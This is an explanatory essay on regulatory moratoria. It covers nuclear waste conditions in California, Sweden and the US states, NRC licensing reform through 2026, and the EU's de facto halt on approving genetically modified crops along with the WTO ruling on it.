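The utilities had reasonable grounds for doubting that the law's purpose was economic. It grew out of Proposition 15, a ballot measure more plainly aimed at safety, and California already had a utilities commission that could reject an uneconomic plant. White answered that voters had rejected Proposition 15. He also reasoned that uncertainty about waste did not vary from plant to plant, so the state could judge it once for all of them. He declined to search for the legislators' real motive and accepted the economic one they had declared.

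The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the NRC in 1977 to stop licensing reactors until it determined that a permanent disposal method existed. The NRC refused because it thought work on disposal was progressing and utilities could store the fuel in the meantime. The utilities argued that California's law conflicted with that decision. White disagreed, since the NRC had found only that new reactors would be safe, not that they would be a good investment. Nobody had to build a reactor, so a utility could comply with both the NRC and California.

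Congress had nearly removed the obstacle a few months earlier. Its Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up a program for building repositories, and a Senate amendment would have declared that the Act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. That would have met conditions like California's on paper, without any waste being buried. The House took the amendment out after witnesses urged it not to interfere with the California case.

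The ruling let states stop nuclear construction as long as their legislatures gave economic reasons. White acknowledged that states had enough authority for nuclear power "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons", and wrote that it was up to Congress to change this. Congress did not do so, and the condition stayed in place.

### Sweden's demand for absolute safety

Sweden imported about 80% of its energy, and in 1975, after the oil crisis, its parliament approved a program of 13 reactors. Five were running when Thorbjörn Fälldin, whose Center Party opposed nuclear power, became prime minister after the 1976 election. According to *Nuclear power divides Swedish coalition*, an October 1978 newspaper report, he had promised to dismantle the industry by 1985 if it could not meet safety conditions. Soon after taking office he reluctantly let the owners of one reactor load it with fuel,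 and many in his own party called him a traitor.

In 1977 the Swedish parliament passed the Stipulation Act. Under the Act, no new reactor could start up unless there was an "absolutely safe" way of managing the final disposal of its waste, according to *Model or Muddle*, a study of the country's waste policy. The Act did not exempt nearly finished reactors, such as the third reactor at Ringhals, on the west coast, which was already waiting for its operating licence.

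In response, the utilities' joint fuel company, SKBF, launched a crash project called KBS (short for *Kärnbränslesäkerhet*, or nuclear fuel safety) and recruited experts from universities and research institutes. It submitted its first report, KBS-1, to the government in November 1977, after nine months. Under this plan, the owners would have their fuel reprocessed, seal the remaining waste in glass and bury it about 500 meters down in granite. SKBF claimed that the plan fulfilled the Act.

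The government had the report reviewed at length, and the rock was the weak point. Groundwater can carry radioactive material through cracks in granite, so the plan depended on finding a large enough block of sound rock. Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, argues that geologists should have studied a particular site until they either found fissures or proved it had enough suitable rock. That would have taken several years, and the industry had reactors ready to start.

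In the autumn of 1978 the government wanted more evidence about the rock, and the coalition parties could not agree on what to do next. Fälldin's government resigned that October. Petersson (1979), in *The Government Crisis in Sweden*, attributes its fall to nuclear power alone. A Liberal minority government under Ola Ullsten replaced it.

Ullsten's government accepted the industry's case in 1979, after more drilling. By then the accident at Three Mile Island had led the Swedish parties to call a referendum on nuclear power, so operators did not load fuel into the waiting reactors until after the vote in March 1980.

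### Why a report was enough in Sweden

Taken literally, the Swedish condition was impossible to meet, because nobody can show that buried waste will be absolutely safe for thousands of years. American regulators had similarly conceded that they could not guarantee the absolute safety of a reactor. Swedish officials made the condition possible to meet by accepting a detailed design, with supporting studies, as proof.

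| | California, 1976 | Sweden, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody had to show | A demonstrated, federally approved technology for permanent disposal | An absolutely safe way to manage final disposal |
| Who could supply the evidence | The federal government | The reactor owners |
| Who judged it | A state commission, subject to the legislature | The national government |
| Reactors under construction | Exempt | Covered |
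| Outcome | No new reactor certified in fifty years | New reactors fuelled from 1980 |

Folkkampanjen argues that the industry got round the Act "with silent, official consent" rather than fulfilling it. The charge has some force, because SKBF had spent only nine months on a problem that lasts for millennia, and the Ullsten government approved a plan that its predecessor had held back. Some new drilling took place between the two decisions, but the change of government was surely the larger change.

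Any case for a repository has to rest partly on calculation, because nobody can run a test lasting thousands of years. California's law, which requires a "demonstrated" means of disposal, has the same difficulty. "Demonstrated" could mean a working repository, a pilot project or a convincing engineering study, and in 1983 the Supreme Court remarked that it would have been useful to know how California interpreted the phrase. Under a generous reading, an American version of Sweden's KBS-1 study with federal approval might have been enough.

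Nobody in California had the same incentive to produce one. Swedish utilities had paid for reactors that stood idle, and every month of delay cost them money. They were also free to do the research themselves. California had exempted the owners of its unfinished reactors, and the utilities that wanted new ones depended on a federal program they did not control.

The Swedish law also led to research that might otherwise have come much later. *Model or Muddle* credits the Act with forcing the industry to act quickly on waste. Even so, the government did not approve construction of a repository until 2022, based on a later design, KBS-3. If Sweden had insisted on a working repository in 1977, its newest reactors would have stood idle for more than forty years.

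### The NRC's forecast and the pause of 2012 to 2014

The NRC itself relied on a forecast. After it refused to halt licensing in 1977, a court case led it to re-examine its evidence. In its 1984 Waste Confidence Decision, the agency found reasonable assurance that a repository would eventually be available and that utilities could store their fuel safely until then. It updated this finding over the years and could rely on it for each new reactor licence without reopening the question of waste.

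As the federal repository program fell behind, the forecast became harder to defend. New York, New Jersey and other petitioners challenged it in *New York v. NRC*. In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Calvert Cliffs* in 1971, set the forecast aside. The judges held that the NRC had not examined the environmental effects of never building a repository, and had not looked closely enough at leaks and fires in the storage pools.

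The NRC then stopped making final decisions on licences that depended on the finding, but its staff kept reviewing applications. The order was named after a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs. The pause lasted two years, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The halt in licensing ended in 2014, when the NRC adopted a new rule. The rule let the NRC base licensing on its study of the environmental effects of storing spent fuel for various periods, including indefinitely, instead of on a prediction of when a repository would open.

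This de facto moratorium lasted two years. The United States was no closer to burying its waste in 2014 than in 2012, but the court had asked only for an analysis, which the NRC could write without having a repository, something it could not build. The moratorium was short for much the same reason as the Swedish one: the body that wanted the licences issued could do the missing work.

### New Jersey's condition, which one applicant met

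New Jersey's restriction came from a 1973 law on coastal development, the Coastal Area Facility Review Act. When Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a bill to change it on 8 April 2026, the state announced the end of a "de facto moratorium" and said the old standard "cannot be met".

But one applicant had met it. Public Service Electric and Gas applied in February 1974 to build two reactors at Hope Creek (New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, *Public Interest Research Group of NJ, Inc. v. STATE*, 1977). The state's environmental commissioner held two public hearings and found that the project sufficiently met all of the law's requirements. A review board unanimously upheld his decision, and the company received its permit on 1 February 1976. Opponents went to court, arguing among other things that the commissioner had too little evidence about what would happen to the spent fuel. The company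 finished one of the two reactors, which still runs.

The wording helps explain how this was possible. Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) shows that the commissioner had to find that the "proposed method for disposal" of the waste would be safe, conform to NRC standards and effectively remove the danger to life and the environment. A proposed method can be a plan, and in the mid-1970s a utility could still plausibly plan on reprocessing, while officials could still expect a federal repository within the life of the plant.

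Both expectations later failed. Lawyers and officials came to read the clause as requiring that a federally approved disposal route already exist. Greenbaum, Rowe, Smith & Davis, a New Jersey law firm, reads it that way, calls it "a poison pill" and dates its effect to the 1980s. New Jersey's condition seems to have become impossible to meet because circumstances changed, though no one made it stricter.

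The new law fixed this with a small change. The commissioner must now judge the applicant's method for "the storage or disposal" of its waste, according to BillTrack50's *S3870* (2026), whereas the old law mentioned only disposal. Storage that complies with NRC rules is now enough. Legislators introduced the bill on 10 March 2026, and it became law 29 days later.

New Jersey therefore ended its stall by rewriting the condition, which no new applicant had met. As evidence of safety, the governor's office claimed that the approved storage methods had a "100 percent effective" record in the United States. Existing reactors had built up that record while new ones waited, so the stall did not prevent people from learning about storage. But a few decades of safe storage cannot show that the waste will be safe for thousands of years, which was the concern behind the original clause. The legislature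 no longer required that concern to be resolved before new plants could go ahead.

Rising electricity bills created the pressure for change. They had been a central issue in the election Sherrill won, and her office presented the law as a way to increase supply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also cites the strain AI and data centers have put on energy systems. Sherrill has since signed another law to begin procuring new nuclear plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Gov Sherrill signs bill to begin nuclear procurement in NJ*.

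### The other repeals

In 2016, forty years after California's law, Wisconsin became the first state to fully lift its restrictions. The U.S. Department of Energy lists Wisconsin and the next three states in the table below as having removed theirs completely.

| State | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 | Restrictions lifted in full |
| Kentucky | 2017 | Restrictions lifted in full |
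| Montana | 2021 | Restrictions lifted in full |
| West Virginia | 2022 | Restrictions lifted in full |
| Illinois | 2023 and January 2026 | Partly lifted, then lifted in full |
| New Jersey | April 2026 | Condition rewritten to accept storage |

The United States still has no permanent repository, so none of these states can have dropped a waste condition because it had been met. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favors new reactors, attributes the recent repeals to rising demand for electricity, climate goals and the hope of attracting nuclear businesses, none of which affects whether the waste can be disposed of.

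Illinois took two attempts to fully repeal its moratorium. Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a full repeal in 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025), but accepted a partial one later that year. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance dates the full repeal to 2025, whereas the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums* places the signing at the start of 2026. About two and a half years after his veto, Pritzker also issued an order calling for at least two gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, roughly two large reactors.

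World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states that still had moratoria in April 2026: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Connecticut had partly lifted its restrictions, and New York kept some restrictions in parts of Long Island.

Not all of these states are waiting for a repository. Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval, and Massachusetts has a list of conditions that includes a statewide vote. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, Oregon requires both a federal repository and a statewide vote, so voters there could still reject a reactor even if a repository existed.

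Some states may keep or add moratoria even as others lift theirs. A study for Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its moratorium (Kaufman 2026, *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*). Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reports that the chair of New York's senate energy committee plans to propose a two-year moratorium, although the governor wants five gigawatts of new nuclear power.

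California legislators began considering an exception for advanced reactors in February 2026, but an exception might not lead to any applications. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council says that no California utility or independent power company has had "the slightest interest" in building more nuclear plants at their present cost. Cavanagh is not neutral, since his name is on the brief that defended the state's law in 1983, but his claim is plausible given how expensive reactors have become. In 1980, by contrast, the district court found that utilities had plans they were ready to revive. The waste condition probably stopped some reactors in its early years, but by 2026 cost alone might have been enough to prevent new ones.

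## How reactor licensing reopened, 1989 to 2026

While California kept its waste condition, the NRC tried to make federal licensing less risky for companies that still wanted to build. In April 1989 it created the combined licence, which lets a company build and run a reactor under a single approval. It issued the first combined licences for new construction in 2012. By the end of 2026, only two reactors licensed this way had started operating.

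### One licence instead of two

Under the old procedure, a utility settled most of the design and applied to operate the reactor only after construction had begun. The NRC's 1989 rule moved these decisions ahead of construction. A company can get a site approved before it commits to a reactor, and a manufacturer can have a standard design certified once for many buyers. A combined licence replaces the separate construction permit and operating licence, and the applicant can rely on a site and a design that the NRC has already approved.

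The NRC did not change its safety standards. More than 70 people and organizations commented on the draft, and some accused the agency of promoting the industry and shutting citizens out. Others said licensing was "the reason" the country had lost nuclear power as an option. The NRC replied that it hoped it had not wasted its effort on "a rule which will never be used".

Congress gave the combined licence a statutory basis in 1992. According to Pielke, Congress wanted to stop opponents from using the operating stage to reopen questions that the NRC had settled before construction. But the new procedure was optional, and the NRC kept the older two-step process alongside it (Federal Register, 2007).

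### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

In 2012 the NRC issued combined licences for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, shortly before the court ruling on waste that held up other licences until 2014. Construction at Vogtle began in 2013, and the reactors came online in 2023 and 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States of America*. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned both reactors there before they were finished. In December 2025 one owner, the utility Santee Cooper, signed a memorandum with the investment firm Brookfield on completing them.

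Vogtle's new reactors cost about $35 billion for 2,200 megawatts. Pielke estimates this at roughly $15,700 per kilowatt, compared with an official estimate of $7,821 for a new large reactor before interest, and about $900 for a gas plant.

Slow licensing cannot explain most of that, because the owners already had permission to build and operate. Pielke, citing a 2023 Energy Department report, says the builders started from an incomplete design, so specifications kept changing during the work. The combined licence was supposed to prevent this, but evidently a regulator can approve a reactor's safety features while the builders still lack many of the drawings they need.

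Inexperience made things worse. About 30,000 workers with no background in nuclear construction learned on the job, and suppliers who had not made nuclear-grade parts for years had to relearn the standards. At various points, 40% to 80% of components failed their tests. Federal quality rules required builders to document each failure and usually redo the work.

NRC staff estimated in a 2010 study, which Pielke cites, that those quality rules add 15 to 25% to construction costs compared with a risk-based approach. If that applied to Vogtle's whole bill, risk-based rules would have cut it to between $28 billion and $30 billion, still more than $12,000 per kilowatt. Regulation during construction therefore added to the cost but was not the main problem. Some of the remaining cost came from the long stall, during which the country lost people who knew how to build reactors.

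### What NuScale paid to be reviewed

Congress requires the NRC to recover its budget from the companies it regulates, and applicants pay for reviews by the hour. Pielke estimates that an application for a combined licence costs $50 million to $100 million in fees, and that the review takes six years on average. Preparing an application can cost far more than the fees, as NuScale found when it sought NRC certification for a small modular reactor, one small enough that factories can make much of it.

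NuScale completed its application of more than 12,000 pages in December 2016, and supplied over two million further pages for the NRC to audit. NuScale said in a Business Wire announcement that it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor, about a year's work for a thousand people, developing the information. NRC staff spent 115,000 hours on the first phase of the review.

The NRC finished its safety evaluation of NuScale's reactor design in August 2020, within the 42 months it had planned. It did not formally certify the design until January 2023 (Fortune, 2023), about six years after NuScale completed the application.

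The $500 million probably includes engineering that NuScale would have needed under any rules, so it overstates the cost of regulation, but it does show how much a newcomer has to risk. If approval were worth $1 billion, as in the earlier hypothetical, a company paying $500 million to apply would need a 50% chance of success to break even, instead of 5%. Public money reduced the risk somewhat. The government had spent more than $400 million on developing small modular reactors since 2014, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* calls NuScale's success a direct result of that support.

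Certification did not make the reactor cheap or permit anyone to build it at a particular site. David Schlissel, an energy analyst, told Fortune that he expected its costs to keep rising and that it could not compete with renewables and batteries. The NRC approved a second NuScale design in May 2025, which it said was two months early. But in *Getting More for Your Money*, an assessment for the think tank Third Way, Freed, Price and colleagues (2026) single out a NuScale project in Romania as having reached a final investment decision. They count NuScale's design among several American ones whose developers plan to build abroad first.

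### Congress and the president push for speed

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework suited to new kinds of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 added that the agency must license efficiently and must not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) reports that the act also lowered some fees and offered prizes for new technology. The act left the NRC dependent on fees.

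President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he accused the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. He gave the agency nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish it.

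Under the revised rules, the NRC must decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor. To enforce the deadline, Trump ordered caps on the hourly fees the agency can recover. He also called for "stringent thresholds" before it can demand design changes during construction. Such demands had helped drive up costs after Three Mile Island. He told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

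Electricity demand explains much of the timing. The order lists artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear power could supply, and technology companies have signed large deals to buy that power. Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart in 2027 or 2028. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from an existing Pennsylvania plant, and Meta has announced agreements for up to 6,600 megawatts by 2035, some of it from reactors not yet built. Trump also wants to reduce dependence on geopolitical rivals. China has 27 reactors under construction, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly*.

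The NRC had begun to move faster before the order. In November 2024 it approved Hermes 2, a demonstration plant in Tennessee, less than 18 months after the developer, Kairos Power, applied (Eurasia Review's *Hermes 2 Construction Permits Approved By US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024) quotes the agency's chair on this). TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the technical review took under 18 months, nine months less than the NRC had estimated. The order may have sped up the last part of that review, but Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* notes that TerraPower succeeded under the existing regulations. The company had also spent years in discussions with the agency before filing its 14,000-page application.

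### A second path through the Energy Department

On the same day, Trump created a way for test reactors to bypass the NRC. He argued in the Federal Register's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) that a reactor that sells no electricity is a research project, so the Energy Department can authorize it if the department has enough control over it. He told the department to approve at least three such reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

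The department chose 11 projects from ten companies, which had to pay their own costs. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) describes five stages of authorization, from a partnership agreement through preliminary and final safety analyses to a readiness review. Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, the last of them 19 minutes after midnight on 4 July. At least two of the four were at Idaho National Laboratory, so the department met Trump's target for the number of reactors but did not fully meet his condition on where they would be located.

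The Department of Energy (2026) described the fourth test as "zero-power", meaning that the chain reaction produced almost no heat. Freed and colleagues compared criticality to idling a car engine, and said in April 2026 that none of the pilot projects had a commercial customer. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* accepted that the pilot reactors were not commercial but defended the program, arguing that earlier developers often went straight from paper to a full-scale plant, so problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix.

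The pilot program somewhat resembles the early phases of a drug trial. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets commercial applicants rely on earlier authorizations by the Energy Department or the military, but they still need an NRC licence to sell power.

### Whether speed weakens the review

Critics of that rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, opponents feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, because military data may be classified and the departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added wording to confirm that its safety standards had not changed.

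The quality of independent review depends on the staff who carry it out. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Four legal scholars argue, in an article summarized by The Regulatory Review, that delays often come from too little capacity at the NRC and related agencies rather than from the rigor of environmental review. If they are right, an agency with fewer experts and shorter deadlines will have to miss the deadlines or review applications less closely.

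The NRC is also narrowing the role of the committee of outside experts that has advised it on reactor permits since the 1950s. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would no longer regularly review the agency's safety research, and the NRC would no longer have to respond within 90 days when the committee recommends a new regulation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

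The objection about independence resembles the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors. Trump has told the NRC that its mission includes "facilitating nuclear power", and has given more authority over test reactors to a department that openly promotes them. None of this shows that any recently approved reactor is unsafe. No commercial plant with one of the new permits has started running, so there is no operating record from which to judge their safety.

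### Permits and construction at the end of 2026

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026 (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*). The table also includes the two earlier Kairos approvals.

| Project | Planned size | Approval | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 1, Tennessee | 35 MW of heat, no electricity | December 2023 | Nuclear construction began in May 2025 |
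| Hermes 2, Tennessee | 50 MW | November 2024 | Groundbreaking in April 2026 |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 345 MW | March 2026 | Groundbreaking in April 2026 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | 300 MW | September 2026 | No construction date announced with the permit |
| Long Mott, Texas | 320 MW from four reactors | November 2026 | Permit issued |

Together, the electricity-producing plants in the table would supply about 1,000 megawatts, slightly less than one of Vogtle's two new reactors. The World Nuclear Association counted no American reactors under construction on 1 October 2026, so it evidently does not count the groundbreakings or the work on Hermes 1.

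These developers have also gone back to the two-step process that the NRC meant to improve on in 1989. TerraPower's permit "does not constitute approval of the design", and the company must apply separately to operate the finished plant. The owners of Hermes 2 and Long Mott must do the same. They probably chose this process because it lets a company with a new kind of reactor start building before it has settled every detail. But it also brings back the old risk that the regulator will ask for changes after the company has spent most of the money.

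Much therefore depends on whether the limits on such changes last. A later president could revoke Trump's orders at once. The regulations the NRC has already adopted would take longer to undo, because the agency would normally have to propose replacements and consider comments. These regulations include an optional licensing framework for all types of reactor, finished in March 2026, and new deadlines for contested hearings, which apply to cases announced from 3 December, according to The National Law Review. The ADVANCE Act will remain in force unless Congress changes it.

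Congress has not written the limits on mid-construction changes into law, and Pielke warns that a future administration could revisit them. The NRC published its main rewrite of the rules for building and modifying plants in July 2026 as a 553-page proposal, according to Power Magazine's *Executive Order 14300*. TerraPower expects to finish construction in February 2031, two years into the next presidency. A company deciding whether to build has to allow for the rules changing again before its plant opens.

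Permits returned before large-scale construction did, which suggests that licensing is no longer the main obstacle to large reactors. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project even though the NRC had licensed it. Freed and colleagues say that American demand for new large reactors "remains theoretical" because investors dislike their size, cost and long schedules. Governments are now offering to take on some of that risk. In June 2026 the Energy Department announced conditional commitments to lend up to $17.5 billion for parts for as many as ten large reactors.

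For smaller designs it is too early to tell. TerraPower broke ground a month after receiving its permit, which suggests that it was waiting for little else. The Texas project had held its permit for only weeks by the end of the year. Trump's target is 400,000 megawatts by 2050, about four times the present capacity. Even if every project in Freed and colleagues' survey reached its maximum planned size and the planned restarts succeeded, the country would still be 289,000 megawatts short.

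## The European Union's halt on approving modified crops, 1998 to 2006

From October 1998, European Union authorities approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years, although seed companies kept applying to sell them. Scientists have altered the DNA of these crops in ways that natural breeding does not. The halt differed from the American reactor case, in which utilities stopped applying to build reactors while the regulator was still granting permits.

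No law or official decision ordered this halt, and the EU denied that it existed, but the United States, Canada and Argentina eventually persuaded a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that it did.

### How an application was supposed to move

*Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) created one approval process for the whole EU. A company had to supply a technical file and an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. Authorities could consent only if they were satisfied that the crop would be safe.

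The Directive allowed applicants to produce the evidence it required, so it avoided the circular demand for evidence that has held up geoengineering. Companies had to run field trials before selling a crop, and they could start with small, contained releases and move to larger ones if the earlier results were reassuring.

| Step | Time limit | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| The company applies to one country's authority, which rejects the application or forwards it with a favorable opinion | 90 days | The clock stops while the authority waits for more information from the company |
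| The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends the file to every other country | 60 days | Any country can object if it gives reasons |
| If the countries cannot agree, the Commission drafts a decision and a committee of national representatives votes on it | None in the Directive, though the chairman may set one for the vote | The Commission can hold back its draft, and it also supplies the chairman |
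| If the committee does not back the draft, the Commission sends it to the Council, where national ministers vote | "Without delay" | The Commission can wait |
| The Council votes | Three months | If it does not act, the Commission must adopt its own draft |
| The first country's authority signs the consent | None | The authority can put off signing |

The Commission also had scientific committees assess crops, although this step was not in the Directive. The fixed time limits in the table add up to about eight months.

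The committee and the Council both decided by qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes. A few hostile governments could prevent a majority, but under the Directive this should only have delayed a crop, because after three months of deadlock the Commission had to approve it. But the three months began only when the Commission sent the file to the Council. If the Commission chose not to send it, nothing else in the procedure forced a decision.

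### How the halt formed

The EU approved nine crop varieties between 1994 and 1998, according to *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, an article by the farm advocacy group Global Farmer Network. Support for the system was already weakening by then. Austria imposed a national ban in 1997, which the EU did not challenge, and in February 1998 the Commission published its *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 90/220/EEC*.

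Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling modified products and tracing them through the supply chain. The five held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council. A qualified majority required 62, so the other ten governments could not form one even if they all agreed.

No applicant could meet this condition, however many trials it ran on its maize, because only the EU's institutions could pass a labeling law. California's waste condition had put utilities in much the same position.

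The Commission could have sent the blocked files to the Council and approved the crops itself when the three months ran out, but it was unwilling to do so. In January 2002, commissioners dropped a plan to ask national leaders to settle the matter at a summit in Barcelona, according to Inside US Trade (2002). People familiar with the discussions speculated that the commissioners feared a public defeat and did not want to give Green parties an issue before the French and German elections. EU officials were also reluctant to sue the blocking governments or overrule their objections to crops that had passed scientific review.

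The Commission's caution had some basis in the law. Under Article 16 of the Directive, a country could provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to consider it a risk. The EU was supposed to rule on each ban within three months, but a government that had just lost a vote could ban the product in the meantime. If the Commission had forced approvals through, the main result might have been more national bans.

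### Why each application looked merely late

In the WTO dispute, EU lawyers relied on the absence of any formal decision to suspend approvals. The three complaining countries had accused the EU both of suspending approvals and of failing to consider applications. According to the WTO panel's report, *European Communities* (2006), the lawyers replied that if somebody had decided to suspend approvals, the complainants should identify the decision. If "suspension" only meant "nothing happening", they argued, it was the same as the alleged failure to consider applications.

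The EU's lawyers also complained about the size of the case. It covered 41 applications and nine national bans, and the complainants had cited more than sixty legal obligations without linking them to particular measures. The lawyers calculated that they had over three thousand possible claims to answer.

*European Communities*, Howse and Horn's legal analysis of the case, describes the EU's argument that each delay to an individual application had its own explanation, such as missing data or a new scientific finding. Such explanations were easy to find, because the Directive's annexes list dozens of topics for an application to cover, including whether the plant might spread excessively and how it might affect species other than its intended targets. An official could nearly always ask another reasonable question, and at the first stage each question paused the time limit for review.

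The delays look less like coincidence when taken together. If each of 27 applications had only a 20% chance of approval over four years (an invented figure), and the outcomes were independent, the chance that none would be approved would be 0.8^27, or about one in 400.

One new scientific worry can delay many crops at once, so real applications are not independent. The lack of approvals therefore points to a common cause, but it does not show whether it was political or scientific. The 1999 declaration is much better evidence, because in it five governments announced in advance what they would do and why.

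### How the WTO panel identified a halt

The United States and Canada began the WTO case on 13 May 2003, and Argentina joined them a day later. The three countries together grew 80% of the world's genetically modified organisms, according to *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal*, an article from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. They had more at stake than sales to Europe. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict modified crops.

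The case depended mainly on the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, known as the SPS Agreement. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and pests. Governments may choose their own level of protection, but they need scientific grounds for their measures and must complete approval procedures without "undue delay".

Since the halt covered every pending application, the panel did not require proof of a formal decision. According to InforMEA's summary, the panel concluded that the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented the approvals through their actions or inaction. Peck (2006) reports in *Summary of the WTO Interim Report in EC-Biotech* that the panel found the June 1999 declaration especially persuasive.

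The complainants dated the halt from October 1998, when approvals stopped. The WTO panel found a general de facto moratorium only from June 1999, the month of the declaration, to August 2003. The period under review ended in August 2003 because the WTO established the panel that month, so the end date does not show that approvals had resumed.

### Undue delay, and the claims that failed

The panel found that the halt had broken WTO rules in one respect, by causing undue delay. It also examined 27 products individually and found undue delay for 24 of them.

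No earlier WTO ruling had interpreted "undue delay". The EU pointed to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in modified organisms, which generally allows 270 days for a decision but lets a country take longer if it needs more information. The panel declined to apply the treaty because none of the three complainants was a party to it. It judged whether a delay was undue by the reasons for it, and set no maximum number of days. The governments blocking approvals had justified the delay by saying that better rules were on the way. The panel's finding implies that a government may not leave applications undecided just because it is rewriting the law.

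The complainants lost their other claims against the halt, including that it lacked a risk assessment and scientific evidence, that it discriminated between countries, that it restricted trade more than necessary, and that the EU should have published it. The US Trade Representative's record of the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, lists most of the provisions cited in these claims as ones the EU had not breached.

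The panel could fault the delay without deciding whether the crops were safe. Nobody had asked it to rule on the EU's right to require approval before sale, and it stated that it had not examined the crops' safety or the conclusions of the EU's scientific committees. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006) lists what the panel left out. The panel treated the halt as a procedural delay, not as a health measure like the approval process, so the requirements for scientific evidence did not apply to the halt.

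Some legal scholars found this distinction artificial. In *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law, Sungjoon Cho argues that the panel could have treated the halt as one way of applying the approval law. The panel would then have had to consider whether the halt had a scientific basis, a "burdensome task" that it avoided through its reasoning. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, goes further and says the halt amounted to a ban on selling any new modified crop.

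The critics are right about the commercial effect, since a five-year wait for an answer keeps a company's seed off the market just as a ban would. But the panel's narrower approach fit the problem, which was that officials had failed to decide. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations of the WTO Dispute Panel* (Lim and Lim, 2006), a briefing for the campaign group Third World Network, points out that the ruling did not oblige the EU to approve anything. The EU could have complied by promptly rejecting the crops under its own rules.

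### The national bans

The panel ruled separately, and more strictly, on the national bans. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine bans on products that the EU had already approved. The SPS Agreement allows provisional restrictions when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel held that this exception did not apply because the EU's own scientific committees had been able to assess these products. Some governments submitted scientific studies, but none produced the kind of risk assessment the agreement requires, so all nine bans violated it.

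To defend the bans, the EU's trade lawyers had to argue that their colleagues' scientific judgments were inadequate. Howse and Horn think the panel should have been more open to that argument. In their view, public distrust may have prompted the bans, but at least some also rested on a serious second look at the evidence. Even on the bans, the panel decided only that the governments had not done the required assessment, and did not decide whether the crops were safe.

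### How approvals resumed

The panel's final report came out in September 2006, more than two years after the EU started approving modified products again, so the ruling cannot have ended the halt.

The EU was rewriting its rules throughout the halt. In March 2001 it adopted *Directive 2001/18/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001), which replaced the 1990 Directive from October 2002. Approvals did not resume, because the blocking governments were still waiting for the rules on tracing and labeling. The Commission accepted the delay. Hagan reports in *EU rules out go ahead for GM crops before fall* that the Commission at one point ruled out new authorizations before the autumn, after some governments worried that companies might get approval before the final rules were in place.

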